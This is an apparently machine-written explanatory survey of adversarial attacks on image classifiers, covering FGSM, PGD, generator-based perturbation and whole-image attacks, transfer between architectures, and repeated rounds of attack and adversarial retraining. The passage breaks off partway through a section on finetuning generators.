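# Generative adversarial attacks on image classifiers and repeated adversarial retraining

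## What are adversarial images, and what is a round of attack and retraining?

An adversarial image is one designed to make an image classifier mislabel it, although a person would label it correctly. Attackers can compute such images one at a time, or they can train a neural network, called a generator, to produce many of them. The simplest defence is to add the adversarial images, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data and retrain the classifier. One attack followed by one retraining is a round. The attacker can start another round by training a new generator against the retrained classifier, and the rounds can continue for as long as both sides have the resources. It is an open question whether this makes the classifier harder to fool in general, or only harder to fool with the images already used against it.

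### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It receives a colour image as a list of numbers, usually a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A 32-by-32-pixel image is then a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network classifier passes this list through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, and there may be millions of them. The network outputs a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

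Training sets the parameters. For each training image, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training software computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times.

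An attack uses the same gradient method as training, but the attacker changes the image and holds the network's parameters fixed (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, MIT lecture notes, 2018). The gradient now gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value went up, and the attacker changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

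Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds colour images in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs, though most classifiers work with a subset of 1,000 classes. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*, that most attack studies use only part of ImageNet because of its size.

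### The budget, and what the attacker knows and wants

Most attacks add a perturbation to a real image. Yuan and colleagues trace this practice in deep learning to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who called the altered images adversarial examples. Most papers still use that name. In a standard illustration, a network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint to see.

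Attacks need a limit, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace the pig with an airliner. The usual limit is a cap on the change to any single pixel value, called the budget and written ε (epsilon). With a budget of 8/255, each red, green or blue value may change by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once. This is a limit in the maximum norm, or L∞ norm. Some attacks instead limit or minimise the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the L2 norm).

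The same budget can appear as different numbers because papers scale pixels differently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) scales pixels from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so its budget of 0.1 is about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale.

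A reasonable budget depends on the images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits after large changes. That is why Mądry and colleagues could use 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, roughly 76/255, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-10. But an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which nobody could label. A budget is therefore a rough stand-in for the real condition, that a person would still label the image correctly.

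Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and must use the classifier's outputs or make the images on a substitute network. A substitute often works because an image that fools one classifier tends to fool others trained for the same task.

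An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack, which is harder, succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, is a white-box attack that takes a single step:

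$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss. The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, +1 or −1, for each pixel value.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 8. If the loss gradient at that pixel is +0.003, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so FGSM sets the value to 128. If the gradient is −0.003, FGSM sets it to 112. A gradient of +0.00001 would also give 128, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, however small the gradient. A value of 252 with a positive gradient would go to 260, above the 8-bit maximum of 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attacker clips such values back into the permitted range, which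 here gives 255.

Changes this small can alter a label because there are thousands of them and they all shift the model's output in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue this using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.05. Changing each pixel value by the full budget of 8/255, in whichever direction raises the total, then adds 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.09.

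This explanation is less certain for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts a basic assumption of the linear account. Even so, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale made one of the 2014 paper's MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

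FGSM uses the gradient at the original image only, and a few steps away the gradient may point elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, starting from a random point within the budget. The random start might change the pixel value of 120 to 123. Three steps could then raise it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection would bring 129 back to 128. If the sign of the gradient flips at the next step, the value drops to 126.

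The choice of attack can change how robust a classifier looks. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks got 56.1% of test images right under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. It got 64.2% right under a black-box attack, which used seven-step PGD images made on an independently trained copy of the network. Even the lowest figure is only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack with that budget.

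### Two meanings of "adversarial" training

FGSM and PGD use the gradient to compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a generator is trained beforehand and then produces each attack image in a single pass through its network.

The best-known use of a generator is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D receives an image x and estimates the probability that it is a real one from the training data. The two train against each other on one objective, which D raises and G lowers:

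$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The paper compares the two models to counterfeiters and police, who each improve until nobody can tell fake notes from real ones. In the ideal case, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D outputs one half for every image. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the conditions that would guarantee reaching this point do not hold when both models are actual neural networks.

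Despite the similar name, adversarial training of a classifier is different from training a GAN. A GAN uses a discriminator to train a good generator, whereas adversarial training uses attacks to train a good classifier. The GAN's inventors already complained that people confused the two, and the MIT notes also warn against it. Generative attacks on classifiers draw on both ideas. The attacker trains a generator, as in a GAN, but against a classifier that sorts images into classes such as "cat" and "truck". The generator succeeds when the classifier picks the wrong class.

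### The steps of a round

A round of attack and retraining goes as follows.

1. The attacker freezes the classifier, so that its parameters stay fixed while the attack takes shape.
2. The attacker trains a generator against the frozen classifier, or runs another attack such as PGD, and makes a set of attack images.
3. The defender gives every attack image its correct label.
4. The defender retrains the classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and attack images.

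The attacker then builds a new attack against the retrained classifier. This attack tests the retraining and starts the next round.

If the defender made the attack images, each one takes the label of the image it was made from. A defender who has only intercepted the images needs another way to label them. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) use a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an attack image from the known images closest to it in pixel distance. This relies on the perturbation being small. For images that look like noise and are far from every known image, they suggest adding a new class to the classifier.

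The mix of ordinary and attack images in the fourth step varies. Thakur and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and added between 9,000 and 50,000 attack images from a generator. Hamm and Mehra used equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images and ran the cycle for 80 rounds on MNIST, with FGSM instead of a generator as the attacker. Their attacked images came only from the current round, so each retraining was close to a best response to the latest attack, meaning the strongest move against a choice the opponent has already made.

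### How standard adversarial training differs

What the literature calls adversarial training usually has no separate rounds. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one image x with label y, the inner part finds the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss. The 𝔼 averages that highest loss over all images, and the outer part minimizes the average over the parameters θ.

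In practice, the software takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on them against the current parameters, updates the parameters once on the attacked images, and goes on to the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case image, so training on attacked images reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

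Standard adversarial training makes new attack images for every update to the classifier, or about 390 times in one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with batches of 128. In a round of attack and retraining, the attack images stay the same throughout retraining. The classifier can therefore learn patterns specific to one generator's images, and the procedure does not penalise weaknesses that this generator did not exploit.

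### Three accuracy figures

Describing a classifier after a round requires three figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy on stored attack images is the share it labels correctly among images made against an earlier version of the classifier, ideally from test images not used in the retraining. Accuracy under a fresh attack is the share it labels correctly among images from an attack built against the retrained classifier. This last figure matters most for security, because a real attacker can also retrain.

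The second and third figures can differ widely. Thakur and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images from DeepFool, a white-box attack that uses no generator. The retrained classifier labelled 90.13% of stored attack images correctly, but a fresh DeepFool attack fooled it on 99%. A high fooling rate is expected because DeepFool enlarges each perturbation until the label changes, with no fixed limit on its size.

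That 99% is a fooling rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. Subtracting it from 100% does not always give the classifier's accuracy on those images, because studies define success differently. Some count a success whenever the classifier's label is wrong. Others count one whenever the label differs from the one the classifier gave before the attack, which may have been wrong already.

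## How does a generator learn perturbations that fool a classifier?

Running seven steps of PGD on each of 10,000 images takes 70,000 forward-backward passes through the classifier, and each additional image takes seven more. Training a generator moves this computation to the start, after which each new image needs only a single pass through the generator.

*GENADA* (2026), a paper on attacking classifiers of time series, puts the difference in a formula. PGD searches for the highest loss separately for every input, whereas generator training solves a single problem for all inputs together:

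$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+G_\varphi(x), y)\big], \qquad \|G_\varphi(x)\|\le\varepsilon$$

The generator has parameters φ, and the classifier's parameters θ stay fixed. Each training step adds the generator's perturbations to a batch of images, feeds the results to the classifier and computes the loss. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier to the pixels, as in FGSM, and then through the generator to φ. If brightening a pixel would raise the loss, FGSM brightens it in that one image. Generator training instead adjusts φ to increase the output for that pixel, which also changes the output for other images. Adjustments that raise the loss on many images accumulate, while those that raise it on one image and lower it on another tend to cancel.

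*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, a generator that made 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimises each image separately took over three hours. These times exclude the generator's training, so the method is mainly useful to an attacker with many images or very little time for each. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters only while training the generator, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-white-box.

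A generator's attack on each image may be weaker than the strongest one the budget allows, because one network can produce only some of the permitted perturbations. *GENADA* proves that, under certain assumptions, this shortfall comes from two errors: the network may be unable to represent the best perturbations, and training may not reach the best parameters.

### Perturbations made for each image

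Hamm and Mehra's attack network (AttNet) is a simple generator with three fully connected layers of 300 units each. It takes in an image and its correct label, and is trained only to raise the classifier's loss within the perturbation budget. The label makes training easier, but the design would work without it. On an undefended MNIST classifier with a clean error of 2.6%, AttNet raised the error to 69.7% at a budget of about 13/255, compared with 44.6% for FGSM. At twice that budget, the error was 99.9% with AttNet and 93.3% with FGSM. FGSM takes only one step, so these results do not show that AttNet would beat PGD.

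The GAP method from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) rescales the generator's output to keep it within the budget. If the largest change in the output is 25 and the budget is 10, GAP multiplies the whole output by 0.4, so a change of −5 elsewhere in the image becomes −2. This preserves the pattern of the perturbation, which clipping would distort by cutting the 25 to 10 and leaving the −5 unchanged.

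GAP's loss for an untargeted attack is minus the logarithm of the classifier's cross-entropy H:

$$L_{\text{fool}} = -\log H$$

Lowering this loss raises H, which makes the classifier more wrong. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so raising H from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.69, the same amount as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. A version for targeted attacks uses log H, with H computed for the label the attacker wants.

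Poursaeed and colleagues tested GAP on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their targets included VGG-16 and Inception-v3, two standard classifier designs. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy after an untargeted attack with a separate perturbation for each image.

| Budget | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | 30.0% | 28.8% | 13.7% |
| 10/255 | 17.7% | 14.6% | 1.7% |
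| 13/255 | 10.6% | 8.6% | 0.5% |

Producing a perturbation for Inception-v3 took 0.28 milliseconds on average. In targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 10/255, Inception-v3 assigned the attacker's chosen label to 89.1% of images, averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes.

A generator learns perturbations for a particular budget, and an attacker cannot simply lower that budget after training. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes a generator for attacking vision-language models, which process images and text together. Perturbations from a generator trained at 16/255 did not stay effective when the researchers rescaled or clipped them to 8/255. A generator trained at 8/255 from the start succeeded on 22.1% of images, about the same as an existing attack (22.5%).

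AdvGAN adds a second network to the design. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The fooling loss falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's target label. The realism loss comes from a discriminator, which tries to tell altered images from real ones, as in a GAN. The size penalty applies only when the perturbation's Euclidean length exceeds a chosen bound c:

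$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big]$$

If c is 3, a perturbation of length 2.5 incurs no penalty and one of length 4 incurs a penalty of 1. The weights α and β set how much realism and perturbation size count relative to fooling the classifier. Because the size penalty discourages large perturbations without forbidding them, Xiao and colleagues also capped the pixel changes in their experiments, at 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

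On MNIST, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. The rate fell to 91.1% without the realism loss, and to 86.2% with only a fooling loss and a plain penalty on the perturbation's length. Surprisingly, the realism loss made the attack stronger, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator to GAP's universal attack. The two groups used different images, classifiers and kinds of perturbation, so the benefit may be specific to AdvGAN's setting.

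People found the altered images about as realistic as the originals. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, each pairing an original with a version altered by AdvGAN under a perturbation budget of 0.01. The workers picked the altered image as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All 100 altered images had fooled Inception-v3.

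### Universal perturbations from random noise

A universal perturbation has to fool the classifier on most images with the same pattern. GAP makes one by feeding its generator a fixed random pattern instead of an image. On VGG-16, at a budget of 10/255, the universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 83.7%, while the generator that produced a separate perturbation for each image reached only 80.8%. The image-specific generator could have matched the universal result by outputting that same perturbation for every image, so training evidently did not find the best solution available to it. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their image-specific generators had settled on simple patterns that changed the label of most images. On Inception-v3, however, the image-specific attack had the higher fooling rate, at 98.3% against 82.7%.

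*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) describes a universal adversarial network (UAN) that takes in 100 random numbers and outputs a perturbation the size of an image. Each new draw gives a new perturbation, so one trained UAN can produce many universal perturbations. The training software scales each perturbation to a fraction of the budget, starting at a value such as a tenth and raising it whenever the loss stops falling. It then adds the scaled perturbation δ′ to the images, clips the sums to the valid pixel range and passes them to the classifier.

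The loss follows from what counts as success. Let c₀ be the label the classifier gives the unaltered image, and let pᵢ be the probability it gives to class i after the attack. The attack succeeds when some other class has a higher probability than c₀. That happens exactly when this margin is negative:

$$m = \log p_{c_0} - \max_{i\neq c_0}\log p_i$$

Training therefore lowers the margin, which is the difference between the log probabilities of c₀ and the most likely other class. The logarithms matter because classifiers often put nearly all the probability on one class. Suppose the attack moves c₀ from 0.9999 to 0.999 and the most likely other class from 0.0001 to 0.001. The difference between the two probabilities hardly changes, from 0.9998 to 0.998, but the margin drops from 9.21 to 6.91, so the loss reflects the progress.

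An attacker has no need to keep pushing on an image once the label has changed. Hayes and Danezis therefore stop the margin from counting below a floor of −κ. They also add a term for the size of the perturbation:

$$L = \max(m, -\kappa) + \alpha\|\delta'\|_p$$

They set κ to 0 and α to 4. A larger κ would train the generator to make the classifier confident of the wrong label.

In an invented example, a classifier with three classes labels an image "cat". Pixels range from 0 to 1, and a perturbation that uses the full budget of 10/255 has a maximum norm of 0.039, so the size term is 4 × 0.039, or 0.16. The loss for this image might change as follows.

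| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Margin | Margin after floor | Size term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Early perturbation | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Later perturbation | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the margin is log 0.90 − log 0.07. The early perturbation fails to change the label from "cat", but it reduces the loss by four fifths. The later perturbation changes the label to "dog" and takes the margin below the floor, so this image no longer affects the direction of training through its margin. The gradient then comes from the images in the batch that still keep their original label. Each one pulls the perturbation towards its own closest rival class, and a single pattern has to work for all of them.

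The size term may not affect training. If the software rescales every output to the same fraction of the budget, the size is constant at each stage and its gradient is zero. GAP omits the term and controls size by scaling alone.

Because c₀ is the classifier's own label, the UAN needs no correct labels.

### How much damage a UAN does

Hayes and Danezis used the UAN to attack three CIFAR-10 classifiers. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, it produced error rates of 66.6% on VGG-19 (clean accuracy 91.2%), 85.1% on ResNet-101 (93.8%) and 75.0% on DenseNet (95.0%). VGG-19 was the hardest to fool, although it had the lowest clean accuracy. None of the three was trained on adversarial images, unlike the VGG-19 network that Hayes and Danezis attacked and retrained over 20 rounds.

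Hayes and Danezis also ran an older attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which builds a universal perturbation by going through images one at a time and adding whatever change is still needed to fool the classifier on each. It produced error rates of 57.2%, 76.0% and 67.9% on the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, seven to nine points below the UAN's. On ImageNet the UAN's lead was smaller, between 0.2 and 3.3 points. With a limit on Euclidean length in place of the pixel budget, the older attack did slightly better on four of the six validation comparisons. Training a generator gave a modest gain in strength over the best existing universal attack, along with a supply of different patterns. Producing varied patterns barely weakened the attack, since a UAN restricted to one fixed set of random numbers scored within about one point of the ordinary version on all three CIFAR-10 classifiers.

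The amount of data the attacker had made a bigger difference. The main results assume that the attacker has all the images the classifier trained on. With only 50 of them, five from each class, the UAN fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of validation images, which is weak given that the classifier already mislabelled about 6% of unaltered images. With 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images, the rate was 80.2%, close to the 85.1% for the full set. Hayes and Danezis state that the amount of data makes no significant difference, but their own 50-image result contradicts this.

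### Transfer to other classifiers

A black-box attacker can train a generator against a substitute network and hope that its perturbations also fool the real target. Hayes and Danezis tested every pairing of their three CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the table below, each row is the classifier the UAN trained against, each column is the classifier it then attacked, and each entry is the attacked classifier's error rate.

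| UAN trained against | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 8.8% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 66.6% | 61.2% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4% | 85.1% | 68.1% |
| DenseNet | 54.3% | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| All three at once | 49.9% | 84.9% | 74.2% |

Every UAN caused every classifier to misclassify about half of the images or more, so keeping a classifier's parameters secret gives limited protection. UANs were still less effective against classifiers they weren't trained on. For example, ResNet-101 had an error rate of 61.2% under the UAN trained on VGG-19, 24 percentage points lower than under the UAN trained on ResNet-101 itself.

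Training a generator against ResNet-101, DenseNet and VGG-19 together gave nearly full strength against the first two but was the least effective option against VGG-19. The loss was a weighted sum over the three classifiers, and the generator may have lowered it mostly by fooling the other two, where gains were easier. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest choosing the weights according to how hard each classifier is to fool.

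GAP's universal perturbations transferred well between similar designs and less well between different ones. With a limit of 2,000 on Euclidean length, a perturbation trained on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 89.6% of images and ResNet-152 on 52.2%. One trained on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%. Training on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised the rate on ResNet-152 slightly, to 54.1%.

An attacker who can send images to the target and read its outputs can do better than rely on transfer. Xiao and colleagues trained a substitute to copy the target's outputs, then trained AdvGAN against the substitute. When they copied the target on ordinary images only, the attack succeeded on 10.3% and 13.3% of images for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. They then alternated between training the generator against the current substitute and updating the substitute using the target's outputs on the generator's latest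 images, which raised success to 78.5% and 81.8%. The substitute has to match the target on attacked images, and the target's outputs on ordinary images give little information about how it classifies attacked ones.

### Newer generators and vision transformers

The classifiers so far are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on every other. Perturbations that fool one kind of network often fail to fool the other. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 test in which perturbations from a learned attacker, trained against one ResNet-18, transferred much better to four other ResNet-18 networks than to four vision transformers.

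One remedy is to train the generator against a transformer. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used two transformers trained on unlabelled images. DINO had learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, which favours overall shape, and MAE had learned to fill in hidden patches, which favours local texture. Their attack, dSVA, trains the generator to make the transformers' internal features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original, without aiming for a wrong label. Wu, Tan and colleagues reasoned that other classifiers depend on similar features.

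Wu and colleagues tested dSVA at a budget of 10 on 1,000 ImageNet images and compared it with two older generators, CDA and BIA. The table shows each generator's average fooling rate over six convolutional networks and five vision transformers.

| Attack | Generator trained against | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 20.1% |
| CDA | a vision transformer | 84.7% | 63.6% |
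| BIA | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 25.1% |
| BIA | a vision transformer | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% |

Switching CDA to a transformer substitute, with no other change, tripled its fooling rate on transformers and brought it level with dSVA. The same switch made BIA much weaker, so a transformer substitute helps only with a suitable loss. dSVA's advantage over the best version of CDA was on convolutional networks, where it was seven points ahead.

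An independent comparison is less favourable to dSVA. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 images. Averaged over eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, dSVA succeeded on 58.5% of images. LTP, a 2021 generator that also trains on differences between internal features, succeeded on 75.1%. LTP was ahead on three of the four vision transformers, including Swin, where it reached 94.1% and dSVA 53.1%.

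The average slightly overstates LTP's performance because it includes ResNet-50, the usual substitute in the benchmark. On a transformer called Visformer, dSVA scored 81.4% in Wu and colleagues' test but 66.1% in the benchmark, despite the benchmark's larger budget. This discrepancy is unexplained, but the two groups probably ran different versions of the attack or the classifier, so the ranking of the newest generators is uncertain.

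Other recent designs concentrate on targeted attacks, where the generator has to make unseen classifiers agree on one particular wrong label:

- *AIM* (2025) gives the generator an extra guide image and uses it to rescale and shift the generator's internal features, because a generator trained on one dataset or substitute tends to overfit to it.
- *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the bare target label with a two-dimensional encoding from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise in steps. The encoding gives the attack more detail about what the target class looks like.
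- *Dual-Flow* (2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model to move the image to an intermediate, altered state, and a second trained process to bring it back within the budget. It handles many target classes and does not need the victim classifier when it makes the images.

Generators do not clearly transfer better than attacks that optimise each image separately. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, LTP was far ahead of a basic multi-step version of FGSM, which averaged 27.7%, but a method that first fine-tunes the substitute network and then attacks each image by gradient averaged 86.4%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) combines the two approaches by optimising each image separately in the compressed representation of a generative model instead of on the pixels. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it succeeded on an average of 86.5% of images across four vision transformers, a gain of 13.7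 points. An attacker who wants the best chance of fooling an unknown classifier may therefore still prefer to optimise each image separately, and use a generator when speed matters more.

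## How do generators make whole images that a classifier gets wrong?

Perturbation attacks take the true label from the original image. In a whole-image attack, the generator produces a complete new image, which need not be close to any real one, so there is no original to take the label from.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from how people would. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also manufacture a new one with a different font or size that drivers would still recognise.

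A generated image has no original to take its true label from, so most attackers use a class-conditional generator, which takes a class as well as random numbers as input. Given the class "3", it should produce a 3, and the attacker treats "3" as the true label. Sometimes the generator produces something closer to an 8. A classifier that labels it "8" is then right, and the attack has failed. In the more careful experiments, people therefore label the images.

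### Searching a fixed generator's inputs

A generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector z, into an image. A small change to the vector usually changes the image slightly, for example by giving a 3 a longer tail. An attacker can search for vectors whose images the classifier mislabels, without changing the generator.

Song and colleagues first train a GAN on real images, with an auxiliary classifier c that helps the generator produce images of the requested class. They then search for one adversarial image as follows.

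1. Choose an intended class s and a wrong target class t, and draw a random starting vector z⁰.
2. Generate the image x = g(z, s) and give it to the classifier f under attack.
3. Compute a loss, and carry its gradient back through the classifier and the generator to z.
4. Adjust z, keep both networks fixed, and repeat.

The loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log f(t\mid x) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-r,\,0\big) - \lambda_2\log c(s\mid x)$$

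The first term falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident of the wrong label. The second keeps each of the m numbers in z near its starting value. If r is 0.1 and a number starts at 0.40, moving it to 0.45 adds nothing to the sum, while moving it to 0.70 adds 0.2. Without this term, every search might end at the same image. The third term falls when the auxiliary classifier still assigns the image to the intended class. This is only a partial safeguard. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a classifier's agreement does not guarantee that an image looks realistic to people.

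Song and colleagues tested the search on two provably robust MNIST classifiers. The stronger one, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, is proven to classify 94.2% of test images correctly under any perturbation within a budget of 0.1. For each classifier, the search produced 1,000 images per digit that the classifier mislabelled. Five online workers labelled each image, with an "N/A" button for images that showed no digit, and the majority vote counted as the true label. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

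The workers confirmed the intended digit for 88.8% of the images that fooled Wong and Kolter's classifier, and for 86.6% of those that fooled the other classifier. These figures exclude searches that failed to fool the classifier, so they don't measure how often the attack works. The proof remains valid because it covers only small changes to existing images.

The results were similar for three classifiers adversarially trained with PGD. Workers confirmed between 84.2% and 91.1% of the images, which included digits, house numbers and faces.

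An attacker can also search without gradients, using only the probabilities that the classifier returns. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) improve a population of 50 or 100 latent vectors over 400 generations. In each generation, the algorithm picks each parent as the best of three randomly chosen vectors, swaps stretches of numbers between parents, and adds random changes to some of the numbers. It then keeps the best vectors for the next generation.

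At its best, the method fooled the classifier with 35% of the images it generated during the search on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. The rates varied widely by class, with 108,399 successes for the digit 3 and only 1,698 for the digit 9.

The score behind these best results has a weakness. It is

$$F = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + 1 - p_k$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities the classifier gives and pₖ is its probability for the intended class. The table shows the score for four invented predictions on an image meant to be an airplane.

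| Airplane | Bird | Cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.98 |

A confident mistake (second row) scores lower than a near-tie between airplane and bird (third row). The search therefore favours images that the classifier finds ambiguous, and people may find some of them ambiguous too. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no study testing this. Ambiguity cannot explain every success, since the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9 for 29% of the successful airplane images, but 35% and 75% are still best read as upper limits.

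*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) describes a newer search that needs far fewer queries. It fits a statistical model that predicts, for any latent vector, how strongly the classifier will favour the target class. The search uses these predictions to choose the next vectors to try, some near the predicted edge of the adversarial region and some inside it. With 650 queries per pair of intended and target classes, it found at least one adversarial image for each of the 20 pairs tried on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The generator's intended class again served as the true label.

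### Finetuning the generator against the classifier

Latent search finds only images that the generator could already make. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) instead finetune the generator's parameters so that it makes images the classifier gets wrong. The attacker can also finetune again after the defender retrains, which Dunn and colleagues did over 30 rounds.

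The generator is trained with two losses. The ordinary GAN loss rewards realistic images of the intended class y. The fooling loss, like the UAN's, is a margin, here the difference between the classifier's score for y and its highest score for any other class.

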